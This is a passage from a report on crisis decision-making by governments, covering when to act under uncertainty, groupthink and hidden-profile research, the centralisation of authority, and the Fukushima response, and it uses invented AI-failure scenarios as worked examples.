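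Ministers can still rely on people who meet the conditions for part of the problem. A network security officer who isolates infected computers every week can probably say at once how to disconnect a hospital without losing patient records. But she may know no more than anyone else about why the hospital's AI system started giving dangerous advice. Ministers should act on her first answer about how to disconnect the hospital, but test her explanation of what went wrong with the AI system.

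### When waiting costs more than a mistake

If nobody's intuition is reliable, the value of waiting for evidence depends on what ministers don't know. *Coping with Uncertainty*, an analysis of 102 accounts of real decisions, found that people distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. They may lack information, not understand the situation, or be unable to tell which option is better. Waiting may bring the missing information or give experts time to explain the situation, but it is less likely to help a minister who has all the facts and finds two options equally good.

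Waiting can also increase the harm. In this invented example, a malicious AI program is spreading among a country's banks and has done £10 million of damage. The damage doubles every *d* days until the government gives the right order, which stops any further damage at once. Waiting *t* days therefore multiplies the damage by 2^(*t*/*d*).

Engineers think the program is spreading through a payment system that the banks share. There is a one in four chance they are wrong, and they need two days to be certain. Closing the payment system by mistake would cost £90 million without stopping the program, and the government would still have to give the right order two days later.

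Suppose the damage doubles every two days, so a two-day wait raises it from £10 million to £20 million. Acting now costs £10 million if the engineers are right and £110 million if they are wrong (£20 million of damage plus £90 million for the mistake). If there is a three-in-four chance that they are right, acting now costs £35 million on average (three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 110), so the government should wait.

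Now suppose the damage doubles every 12 hours. It would double four times in two days, so waiting would bring it to £160 million. Acting now costs £10 million if the engineers are right and £250 million if they are wrong, an average of £70 million. The hasty order is now much the better choice, although it is as likely to be wrong as before. If the damage doubles once a day, both choices cost £40 million on average.

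More generally, let *H* be the damage so far, *p* the chance that an immediate order is wrong and *W* the extra cost of a wrong order. Acting now is better on average when

(1 − *p*) × *H* × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) > *p* × *W*.

The left side is the growth in damage that a correct order prevents, multiplied by the chance that the order is correct. The right side is the expected benefit of avoiding a wrong order. The formula assumes that the investigation will settle the question. If the engineers might still be wrong after two days, waiting is worth less.

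Ministers can also change the calculation by finding an order that does less harm if it is wrong. Suppose the banks could stop the program just as well by checking large payments by hand, and doing this needlessly would cost only £9 million. Acting at once would then be better whenever the damage doubled in less than about five days. This is a strong argument for temporary measures that a government can easily reverse, provided they act on the suspected fault.

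Real harm eventually stops doubling, because a program runs out of banks to attack. Early on, though, it can grow faster than people expect, as it did in Britain in March 2020, when the government acted late on Covid-19. The first figures may also be misleading. Suppose officials in the invented case counted £2.5 million of damage yesterday and £10 million today. The damage seems to have doubled twice in a day, so they should act. But if some banks were slow to report, and yesterday's true figure was £7 million, the damage is doubling only about every two days and they should wait for the engineers. A few calls to the banks about when their losses began could show how fast the damage is really growing.

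## How groups suppress doubts and overlook facts

The official who phones the banks might learn that the damage is growing slowly enough for the government to wait for its engineers. Her news is useful only if the ministers hear it. She might keep quiet because the prime minister has already said he wants to close the payment system, or because she assumes everyone knows. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures separately. Research on groupthink deals with doubts that people suppress, and experiments on hidden profiles deal with facts that people fail to share.

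### Janis's chain of causes

Janis based his theory of groupthink on famous decisions. In 1972 he contrasted American failures, such as the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he came to consider his best example. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) lay out the theory as a chain of causes, then criticize it.

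The chain starts with cohesion, meaning that members value the group and want to belong to it. Janis thought that groupthink required at least moderate cohesion, but that cohesion alone did not produce it. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its leader promotes his own solution, if it has no methodical way of deciding, or if its members share a background and an ideology. Low self-esteem after a recent failure also raises the risk, as does stress, especially when members fear a loss and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

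Members then start to put agreement first. Janis listed eight symptoms, and a close-knit cabinet that has just decided to close the payment system might show all of them. The ministers feel that they cannot fail and that their actions are morally right. They explain away warnings and think the attackers are fools. A minister with doubts keeps them to herself, so her colleagues believe that everyone agrees. When someone does object, the others press him to be loyal. An aide holds back an engineer's memo to spare the prime minister, acting as what Janis called a "mindguard". The group then makes the procedural errors Janis listed, such as having no contingency plan, which make success unlikely.

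Janis wrote in 1989 that groupthink should be diagnosed only when practically all of its symptoms are present, along with the conditions that cause them and the faults that follow.

### Evidence from historical decisions

In 1992 Philip Tetlock and four colleagues tested the theory on ten decisions, Janis's original seven and three more that he had suggested. Using books and articles about each decision, they sorted a standard set of statements by how well each described the group. They then compared the results with the patterns they would expect from groupthink and from a vigilant group. Esser considers this the most rigorous study of historical cases.

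Tetlock's team agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases and also found groupthink in Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany. The American attempts to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez* from Cambodia and the hostages from Iran did not fit the pattern, although both went badly. The team also estimated how strongly each part of the theory was linked to the next. The search for agreement was strongly linked to poor organization and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and a stressful situation. But ten cases are very few for estimating a chain of causes, and the people who wrote the books knew how each decision had ended.

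Clark McCauley had reached a similar view in 1989. He reexamined Janis's cases and counted the missile crisis as two decisions, which gave him six with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive and faced an outside threat, so neither condition could explain why only some had gone wrong. The best predictors were insulation from outsiders, a leader who promoted his own solution, and members who resembled one another. But the contrast was modest. By Aldag and Fuller's count, the conditions that varied were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions and 5 out of 12 in the other two.

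McCauley's result is compatible with Janis's claim that cohesion is necessary but not sufficient. A more damaging objection is that some of the groups may not have been cohesive. The psychologist Bertram Raven found that loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong held Nixon's men together at the time of Watergate, although they did not particularly like one another. Janis replied that Raven had counted 12 people when only five made the crucial decisions, and that those five were on good terms. Paul 't Hart, a Dutch political scientist, later took a view similar to Raven's of the Iran–Contra affair, in which officials did what they thought President Reagan wanted. Dependence on a leader can probably silence people at least as well as friendship can.

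McCauley also asked whether members had really been persuaded. In the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some had agreed in public while disagreeing in private. In the other four groupthink decisions, they had come to believe in the plan. Private conversations can therefore help prevent groupthink by bringing out doubts that ministers are hiding, but only if the ministers haven't already been persuaded.

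### Evidence from experiments

Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink. In one, Matie Flowers (1977) had teams of students decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. She trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite ideas. Teams whose leaders invited ideas proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. It made no difference whether the team members were friends or strangers. Carrie Leana (1985) also found that teams with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions. These teams tended to adopt the leader's choice, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other teams did.

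Aldag and Fuller object that the finding about leaders is nearly true by definition, since a leader who doesn't allow others to explore alternatives will hear fewer of them. The objection applies less to the number of facts members mention, because a leader can announce a preference without stopping anyone from stating a fact.

The evidence on cohesion is much weaker. Leana found more self-censorship in groups that were not cohesive, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) did a meta-analysis of nine experiments and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion may do harm in large groups when it rests on personal liking. Marlene Turner and colleagues (1992) threatened some groups by telling them that videos of poor performances would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made some of the worst decisions,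 but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat. A friendly cabinet in an acute crisis is both cohesive and threatened, so this result is a reason not to dismiss Janis's worry altogether.

Only one laboratory study looked at insulation. In that study, insulated groups considered fewer options and made poorer decisions, as Janis expected, but they also consulted experts more often. The evidence against insulation therefore comes mainly from historical cases.

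### Whether groupthink is a single syndrome

Aldag and Fuller observed in 1993 that nobody had tested the whole theory and that no study had fully supported it. They also criticized the habit of studying only disasters. Even if every failed cabinet had a confident leader, we would learn little from that unless successful cabinets had less confident ones.

Aldag returned to the theory in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (2022) and was harsher. He describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park, published in 2000, that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two received significant support, and in seven cases the result was significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also complains that people now use the word for any process that comes before a bad decision, which makes it useless as an explanation. (Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used it 15 times when he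 gave evidence to MPs about Covid-19.)

Some symptoms of groupthink may even help a group in a crisis. In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) surveyed 108 employees from 30 teams in five large corporations. Each team chose a recent crisis that had been threatening, surprising and urgent, and its members answered questions about how they had dealt with it. The survey measured six of the eight symptoms, which formed two clusters.

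One cluster consisted of pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away bad news. As Janis would have expected, teams with more of these reported more procedural faults (a correlation of 0.44), but the link with poor performance was not statistically significant. The other cluster consisted of the supposed illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and the belief that the group was morally right. Teams with more of these reported fewer procedural faults and better performance, with a correlation of 0.47.

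This doesn't show that illusions are good for a team. The members rated their own performance, and people whose team succeeded may remember it as more united than it was. To reduce the effect of any one person's mood, Choi and Kim compared answers from one half of each team with answers from the other, but both halves knew how the crisis had ended. Their questionnaire also couldn't distinguish an illusion from a justified belief. It measured invulnerability by asking whether members had been confident of producing good solutions, and members of a competent team should answer yes.

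The study still undermines the idea that the symptoms occur together, because the two clusters had opposite relationships with nearly everything else. It also gives some indirect support to Janis's concern about insulation. Teams that did more to communicate with outsiders and obtain resources from them reported better results, with a correlation of 0.56.

Governments therefore have good reason to worry when a leader announces his solution early, and some reason to worry when a group hears from few outsiders. They have much less reason to think a group is in danger because its members get on well, or that one symptom of groupthink means the others are present.

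### Facts that only one person knows

A group can also decide badly when nobody is suppressing anything. A hidden profile is a problem that group members can solve best only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying such problems experimentally in 1985.

In the earlier example, blackouts began with a fault in a foreign company's solar inverters. Three ministers must choose between option A, banning the inverters, and option B, making the company restore its previous software. All three know two facts that favour the ban: the company concealed an earlier fault, and a ban can take effect today. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. The energy minister knows that the blackouts began the day after a software update. The trade minister knows that a ban would leave a million installed inverters running. The technology minister knows that the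 company can restore the old software everywhere overnight.

If every fact counts equally, each minister sees two reasons for the ban and one for restoring the software, so all three vote for the ban. But together they know three reasons for restoring the software and only two for the ban. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a criminal case with the same structure, in which three people share two pieces of incriminating evidence and each also holds a different piece that points to innocence.

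Discussion could bring out all the unshared facts, but it probably won't. If each of *n* people who know a fact has a chance *q* of mentioning it, the chance that the group hears it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 50%, the ministers have about an 88% chance of hearing each shared fact, a 50% chance of hearing each unshared one, and only about a 13% chance of hearing all three unshared facts. If three more ministers join who know only the two shared facts, the chance of hearing each shared fact rises to 98%, while the chance for each unshared fact stays at 50%.

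Experiments have produced similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but did not necessarily decide better. Researchers usually calculate such ratios from odds. If they did so here, then on a task that 80% of fully informed groups solve (odds of four to one), only a third of groups with a hidden profile would succeed (odds of one to two).

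Hearing a fact once may not be enough to change anyone's mind. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that people are more likely to raise shared arguments and also repeat them more often, so the company's earlier concealment might come up five times and the software update once. *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that groups also tend to keep the option most members preferred beforehand. A minister who arrived in favour of the ban may dismiss the date of the update as a coincidence.

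The figure from the meta-analysis does not measure how often cabinets make this mistake, because experimenters deliberately arrange the shared facts to mislead, whereas in real life the facts everyone knows often support the right choice. But in an AI incident, the important facts are likely to be scattered among the company's engineers, a security agency and the people who use the system, and ministers may all have read the same misleading news reports.

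### Biases that everyone shares

Pooling facts will not help much if everyone misreads them in the same way. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can make leaders more aggressive: the tendencies to undervalue a proposal because an opponent made it, to assume that an opponent did harm on purpose, and to take risks to avoid a loss. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals, and neither having a leader nor deciding as equals reduced the biases significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

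Averaging ministers' estimates reduces their separate random errors but not an error they all share. Suppose each minister overestimates the chance that a foreign state caused the blackouts by 20 percentage points, and also makes a separate random error of typically 15 points in either direction. One minister's typical total error is √(20² + 15²), or 25 points. If nine ministers average their estimates, the random errors largely cancel and the typical total error falls to √(20² + 15²/9), or about 20.6 points. Adding more ministers with the same bias could not bring it below 20 points.

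Real leaders have more experience and more at stake than the participants did. Joshua Kertzer nevertheless applied the findings to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that group deliberation was unlikely to make Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after early setbacks. Diversity may still be useful, since people from different backgrounds may know different facts. But the experiments suggest that a government cannot rely on a meeting to correct an assumption everyone already holds, such as that an AI failure must be an attack.

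### Groups that are new or divided

Many high-level bodies cannot agree at all, according to 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius in *Beyond Groupthink* (1997). Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne later called this problem polythink. Most advice about groupthink assumes instead that a group will agree too easily.

A divided cabinet may put off its decision or combine incompatible plans. Some ministers might want to disconnect the inverters from the internet while others want the company to restore the old software remotely. Ordering both would satisfy everyone, but the company cannot reach an inverter that is offline. Encouraging more dissent would not help these ministers, because they need someone to choose or a rule for choosing without unanimity. In one experiment that Esser cites, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

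A chapter in *Beyond Groupthink* offers "newgroup syndrome" as a rival explanation of the Bay of Pigs. In this account, people who have just begun working together don't yet know their roles or how much criticism is acceptable, so they look to the leader and keep quiet. Their silence can resemble groupthink even though they have had no time to become close. Leana likewise argued that members of established groups feel secure enough to challenge one another. In an AI incident, ministers, security officials and company engineers may be meeting for the first time, and the engineers may not know whether they are allowed to contradict a minister.

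### Bringing out doubts and missing facts

A leader can start by keeping his preference to himself, which requires no preparation. In an experiment by Richardson (1994), groups with less directive leaders mentioned more facts and showed less self-censorship, but took more time to decide. The extra time may not be worth it in a familiar emergency, where Post and her colleagues found that teams did better with a leader who gave instructions.

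To deal with hidden profiles, each person can state the facts that the others probably don't know, and someone can write them down, before anyone argues for an option. At two minutes each, a group of 12 would need 24 minutes. This fits the model in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012). The paper argues that a group can do better than its members would alone if it attends to how much information people discuss and absorb, and to how one-sidedly they do so.

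A devil's advocate is someone the leader appoints to argue against the preferred plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. *Uncovering hidden profiles* recommends the technique only for teams used to criticizing ideas constructively, and warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. This is plausible because an advocate can attack a plan without knowing the fact that would defeat it. There seems to be no good measurement of how long this takes, but an official who already knows the plan could probably prepare objections in half an hour.

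Colleagues may discount these objections because they know the advocate is playing a part. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that authentic dissent works better, and that it can make others think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate. A prime minister could make a few phone calls before the meeting to find someone who already disagrees, such as an engineer who thinks old cables caused the blackouts, and give her ten minutes to explain why. If nobody disagrees, an assigned advocate is the next best choice.

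If the harm is growing slowly, a group can also hold what Janis called a second-chance meeting, where members reconsider a provisional decision before it becomes final. He suggested that they discuss the decision with trusted associates outside the group before the meeting. Waiting overnight might give them enough time, but it would not be worth the delay if the damage doubled every few hours.

In multiple advocacy, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972, several advisers each argue for a policy they actually favour, and the leader hears them all before choosing. A manager with no policy of his own to promote makes sure the debate is fair. George thought this would work only if the advocates had comparable information, staff and influence, the leader took part, and there was enough time for a real debate. The evidence for it comes mainly from the history of foreign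 policy rather than from experiments, so it is hard to say how much it improves decisions.

A full version would normally take days. With only an afternoon, two small teams could spend an hour preparing, one to argue for banning the inverters and the other for restoring the software, and then question each other for half an hour in front of the prime minister. The manager's hardest job would be to give both teams the same information. A team with the manufacturer's engineers on its side could win because nobody else had seen the software's records, so the manager would have to obtain those records for both teams before they began preparing.

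## What happens when decisions move to the top

A prime minister who has heard both teams argue about the inverters may still be the wrong person to choose between them. The engineers who run the grid know far better what a software change will do, but nobody elected them to decide which towns should go without power. In a crisis, such decisions tend to move up to a smaller group of people. Researchers call this the centralization thesis. It goes back to work Charles Hermann published in 1963 and matches the tightening of control that threat-rigidity predicts, but it has important exceptions.

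### Where authority goes in a crisis

In *Crisis Decision Making* (1993), Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin re-examined the thesis and pointed out that researchers use "centralization" for three different shifts. A few people at the top may take over a decision, as a small circle did with the US order on AI models in June 2026. Central government may take over decisions from towns and regions. A country may also turn to a strong leader with emergency powers and expect parliament not to interfere.

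All three happen often, but much of the early evidence came from international crises, which presidents and cabinets would handle anyway. The three researchers found several other patterns in riots, accidents and disasters.

Sometimes authority moves down. After an explosion aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, flight managers on the ground still hoped for a moon landing, but the astronauts had felt the jolt and had a better idea of the damage. Ground control gradually gave them a larger part in bringing the craft home. Nobody had planned this, but governments can also delegate in advance. American presidents since Eisenhower have authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike disables Washington. In other cases people on the spot act on their own, as East German border guards did when a crowd pressed them to open the Berlin Wall in 1989.

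In other crises, nobody decides. In 1966 the mayor of Amsterdam received increasingly urgent notes that a mob was turning on a newspaper, but he neither acted on them nor told the advisers in the room. At the Heysel football stadium in Brussels in 1985, 39 people died after Liverpool fans attacked Italian spectators. Police officers had watched the trouble build for 25 minutes. Their orders were vague, they could not reach their commander, and they were not allowed to contact anyone above him.

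Agencies may also fight over who is in charge, or insist that the problem is someone else's. Leaders sometimes have good reasons for not deciding. The Belgian interior minister stayed at his flat during the Heysel disaster and let officials at the stadium decide whether the match should go ahead, because they could judge the situation better.

't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin suggest that the pattern depends on time pressure and on how the organization worked before the crisis. In a rigid hierarchy with very little time, they expect leaders to take more authority while people at the scene freeze. In a looser organization, they expect leaders to give up control and people at the scene to act. They did not test these hypotheses, and their cases show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. If they are right about hierarchies, the combination is dangerous, because operators would wait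 for orders from leaders who have too many other decisions to make.

### Why leaders take control

*The Politics of Crisis Management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) notes that most countries have legal arrangements that shift decisions in a crisis to the national government and a few office-holders. Since 2010, Dutch law has done something similar within regions by having the mayor of the largest city direct the response.

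Leaders also take control because a problem is too big for the people who would normally deal with it. The larger the crisis, the higher the level at which decisions are usually made, according to *Decision Making and Coordinating* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016). After suicide bombers attacked London on 7 July 2005, the authorities had to make a choice for the whole city that no station manager could have made: keep public transport closed, which left the city in chaos, or reopen it when there might be more bombs.

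A less respectable reason is that leaders want the public to see them in charge. The Belgian minister had promised to take responsibility for whatever the officials at the stadium decided, but the press and parliament still attacked him as indifferent. A minister who expects the same treatment may take over a decision he can't improve. Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers add that leaders who gain power from crises have an incentive to call more problems crises.

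### Queues, summaries and operational detail

When decisions move up, they have to wait for the person at the top. Suppose a prime minister can settle six questions an hour on average, and officials send him three an hour at random times. In the standard model of a queue with one server, each question waits an average of 10 minutes. If officials send five an hour, the average wait rises to 50 minutes, even though he can settle six. If they send more than six, the queue keeps growing. If officials settled two of the five questions themselves, the average wait for the other three would fall back to 10 minutes.

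Overloaded leaders sometimes hand decisions back. In December 1975, Dutch ministers were dealing with gunmen who had seized a train when a second group took over the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. The official plan put national authorities in charge of terrorist incidents, but ministers gave the city's mayor a prominent role in managing the second siege.

Reports also lose their caveats on the way up. A technician may tell her manager that a valve is probably closed but that the gauge could be faulty. The manager has ten such reports to combine, so he writes that the valve is closed. When a minister reads this, nobody in the room knows there was any doubt.

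A leader who distrusts such summaries may start phoning the technicians directly. The calls can correct a mistake, but each one takes a technician away from fixing the fault. A leader who has learned a few technical details may also be tempted to give technical orders. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick has warned that the person in authority is not necessarily the most competent person to deal with the crisis.

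### When coordination needs a centre

The usual argument for accepting these costs is that someone has to make the parts of a response fit together. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) examined this argument with an economic model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*. The organization in their model has two divisions. Each division's decision must suit local conditions, which only its own manager knows, but also stay close to the other division's decision. Managers favour their own division, whereas headquarters cares about both equally. Nobody can check whether a manager's report is true or commit in advance to how they will respond to it. The organization can only choose who makes the decisions. Either headquarters makes both after hearing from the managers, or each manager decides separately after the two have talked.

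Suppose a failing power grid has a northern and a southern region. To protect its own equipment, the north should cut power use by 20% and the south by 40%, but unequal cuts strain the line between them. If *n* and *s* are the two cuts, in per cent, and *k* is the importance of keeping them equal, the losses are

north: (*n* − 20)² + *k*(*n* − *s*)²

south: (*s* − 40)² + *k*(*n* − *s*)².

Headquarters wants the smallest total loss. It orders cuts of 25% and 35% if *k* is 0.25, and about 30% for both if *k* is very large.

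Now suppose the southern manager is honest, the northern manager cares only about the north, and headquarters believes them both. When *k* is 0.25, the northern manager does best by claiming he needs a cut of 16% when he really wants 20%. When *k* is very large, he does best by claiming he needs almost no cut, because headquarters will average his claim with the south's 40% and give him the 20% he wants. So the more coordination matters, the more a manager gains by exaggerating. Headquarters expects this and discounts what it hears, which leaves it with less usable information.

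Managers who make their own decisions communicate better when they have a greater need to coordinate, because each can avoid mismatched decisions by listening to the other. Alonso and colleagues found that managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but that the difference vanishes as coordination becomes more important. Leaving decisions with the managers can therefore be better even when coordination is vital, provided they care enough about each other's results. According to Kellogg Insight's 2008 summary of the research, headquarters should decide only when managers strongly favour their own divisions or the divisions are very different.

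The model has no queues or deadlines, and its headquarters is impartial, which a cabinet may not be. Ministers can also check some reports, such as a temperature reading, which should discourage exaggeration. The exception for biased managers still matters in a technological accident. A company whose reactor or AI system has failed may care much more about its own losses than about its neighbours', and then the government has a good reason to step in.

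### Fukushima, 11 to 15 March 2011

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors later melted down. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant and expected to report to the nuclear regulator, which would inform the prime minister, Naoto Kan. Within hours, Kan's office was trying to manage the accident directly.

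A government committee, a parliamentary commission and an independent investigation studied what followed. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter of the government committee's final report (2012), describes a slow start to the government's response. TEPCO told the regulator at about 16:45 that the plant had reached the legal threshold for a nuclear emergency. Kan asked officials about the reactors and the law, but they could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the legal texts. He then left to meet other party leaders, and the government did not declare an emergency until 19:03. The parliamentary commission found that Kan had not fully understood that the rest of the official response depended on this declaration.

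Kan's office was also badly arranged for the task. The crisis centre was in the basement, where mobile phones did not work, while Kan and his ministers met first on another basement level and later on the fifth floor. According to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up to the independent investigation, the crisis centre and the politicians drew up separate evacuation plans. The politicians also arranged to send generator trucks to the plant when the crisis centre was already doing so. When a reactor building exploded on 12 March, the ministers learned about it from television.

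Pressure was building in the first reactor's containment vessel. Venting it would release some radioactive steam but might stop the vessel from bursting. TEPCO and the government agreed during the first night to vent, but by morning the plant had not done so, and the regulator could not tell ministers why. Without electricity, workers had to open valves by hand in a dark and radioactive building, and they were also waiting for people nearby to leave. Kan believed he understood nuclear technology better than his colleagues did, so he flew to the plant and met its superintendent, Masao Yoshida, just after 7:00. The parliamentary commission concluded that the visit took up the staff's time and attention and confused the chain of command.

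According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, Yoshida ordered preparations at about noon on 12 March to pump seawater into the first reactor, and TEPCO's president approved. Pumping began that evening. Prime Minister Kan and his advisers were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear reaction, and a TEPCO executive in the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop. Kan had not ordered a halt, but the executive apparently assumed that the company should wait for his approval. TEPCO's head office accepted the instruction, but Yoshida secretly told his staff to keep pumping.

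The government committee found that advice from the prime minister's office usually made little difference, because Yoshida had already reached the same conclusion. When he and the office disagreed, the company generally gave the office's advice priority. At the third reactor, for example, Yoshida had prepared to use seawater but switched to fresh water, which ran out about three hours later. Technical advice from the top could improve the response only when it differed from Yoshida's plan, and in those cases it came from people who knew less about the plant than he did.

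Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive material would spread. Nobody knew how much the plant was releasing, so officials ran the system with assumed figures. They sent some results to the crisis centre, warning that these were unreliable, and nobody showed them to Kan. The government ordered evacuations in widening circles around the plant, and some people fled north-west, where the contamination turned out to be worst.

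The independent investigation concluded that SPEEDI could not be a basis for evacuation orders when the type and amount of the release were unknown. This is a fair defence of officials who could not predict doses, but calling the results unreliable hid another possible use. If the wind forecast is right and one village would receive ten times another's dose from a small release, it would also receive ten times the other's dose from a large release of the same material at the same time. The forecasts might therefore have helped people choose a direction, although the wind kept changing and nobody knew when the largest release would come.

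On the night of 14 March, Yoshida thought everyone except the people needed to control the reactors might have to leave. A TEPCO vice-president passed this on to the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, who phoned ministers for approval but did not clearly say that essential staff would stay. The chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, took this to mean that TEPCO wanted to abandon the plant. He and his colleagues debated the request until about 3:00, without knowing that workers were still trying to get water into the second reactor. They then told Kan, who said a total withdrawal was unacceptable.

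Yoshida's idea had passed through four people (himself, the vice-president, Shimizu and Edano) on its way to Kan. If each had a 90% chance of passing on the point about essential staff, it had about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching Kan. At about 4:00 Kan asked Shimizu directly whether the company meant to withdraw, and Shimizu said no. Later that morning about 650 people left and about 70 stayed.

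Kan also proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's head office, which had a video link to the plant, and Shimizu agreed. The independent investigation criticized Kan for micromanaging the accident, but it found that the joint headquarters, which had no clear basis in law, improved the flow of information and helped the government organize its response. The parliamentary commission was harsher, finding that TEPCO's head office ended up relaying the wishes of the prime minister's office when it should have supported the plant. It also doubted that Kan had prevented a total withdrawal, since the plant's staff had never planned one.

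These judgments are mostly compatible. Kan did harm, or at least took a needless risk, when he and his advisers intervened in technical choices. He was more useful when he made the company share what it knew, which only someone with his authority could have done so quickly. By then the crisis was four days old. If the joint headquarters had existed on the first night, he might have had less reason to fly to the plant.

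### Which decisions belong at the top

Elected leaders should make the choices that weigh some people's interests against others'. At Fukushima, someone had to decide whether workers should risk their lives to protect the public, and how much hardship evacuees should bear to avoid radiation. Leaders must also use the powers that the law gives only to them, and send help that no company or town has the authority to send.

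Leaders should also settle who is in charge. When the army, police and fire service began spraying water on the plant's spent fuel, the unclear chain of command caused confusion. On 20 March, Kan put the army in charge of coordinating the work from a base near the plant, but he did not tell it where to spray.

Operators should normally decide how to carry out an aim. Many decisions can be divided between ministers and operators. Ministers should decide whether to release radioactive steam near people's homes, while plant staff should decide when and how to open the valves. Seawater would ruin an expensive reactor, so ministers might reasonably have feared that TEPCO would hesitate to use it. They could have told Yoshida to put public safety before the reactor and let him choose which water to use.

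Japan adopted part of this division in 2012. An amended law prevents the prime minister from overriding the new regulator's technical judgments about nuclear plant safety. Asia Pacific Initiative reports that major evacuation decisions remain with his office.

Little direct evidence shows that such a division improves results. In a summary for ICMA, an association of local government managers, Hala Altamimi concludes from research on a national survey of American city governments that a middle course works better than complete centralization or involving everyone in every decision. But the research concerned changes such as reorganizations and new IT systems, which take much longer than an acute crisis. Post and colleagues' experiment with emergency teams offers some indirect support, since leaders who asked for ideas did better in unfamiliar emergencies.

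Delegation also fails if the operators don't understand the fault. Operators improvised at Three Mile Island and in the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, and it didn't help in either case. A government therefore needs its own or independent engineers who can question an operator's plan without taking over the work.

In the earlier example of the hospital AI system, the minister should decide whether hospitals must stop using the faulty version that night, even if patients then wait longer. She should let the manufacturer's engineers and the hospital laboratories decide how to do it. If the manufacturer resists because it fears lawsuits, she should overrule it and ask an independent engineer to check that the method will work.

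## Whether better procedure brings better outcomes

Checks by an independent engineer, devil's advocates, rival teams and second-chance meetings all take time. A government should spend that time only if careful procedure makes a good result more likely. Since nobody can assign careful and careless cabinets to real crises, political scientists have tested this by counting the faults in how leaders decided in past crises and checking whether the crises with more faults ended worse.

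### Nineteen American crises

The 19 crises that Herek and colleagues studied took place between 1947 and 1973. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and whether it had increased international conflict. Crises in which the president and his advisers had committed more of Janis's procedural faults tended to end worse on both measures. According to Esser, the team scored faults and outcomes independently.

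Neither measure is quite the same as the quality of the outcome. A president who goes to war to protect an ally will increase international conflict even if he achieves exactly what he wanted.

With only 19 cases, chance could also affect the result a lot. Suppose the correlation between faults and bad outcomes was 0.64, which would be strong for this kind of research. To find its margin of error, researchers usually convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which gives 0.758. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.25 for 19 cases, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from about 0.27 to 1.25. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of about 0.26 to 0.85.

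If half of all crises were handled carefully and half ended well, a correlation of 0.26 would mean that 63% of the careful decisions ended well, compared with 37% of the careless ones. A correlation of 0.85 would mean about 93% and 7%. Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 19 crises as unrelated. Only five presidents held office in those years, and a president who runs one meeting badly will probably run the next one badly too.

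### Separating the group from its situation

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They defined each feature of the process in advance and coded it after reading case studies extensively, while 21 foreign-policy experts rated the outcomes in a survey. They also separated three possible influences on the outcome: the situation (such as stress and lack of time), the structure of the group, and how well the group processed information.

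The situation had very little effect on the outcome or on how well the group handled information. Group structure and information processing were both significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict. None of these decisions dates from the years that Herek and colleagues covered, so the link between procedure and outcome also appeared in new cases. This is the best evidence that the link was not a fluke of the original 19 cases.

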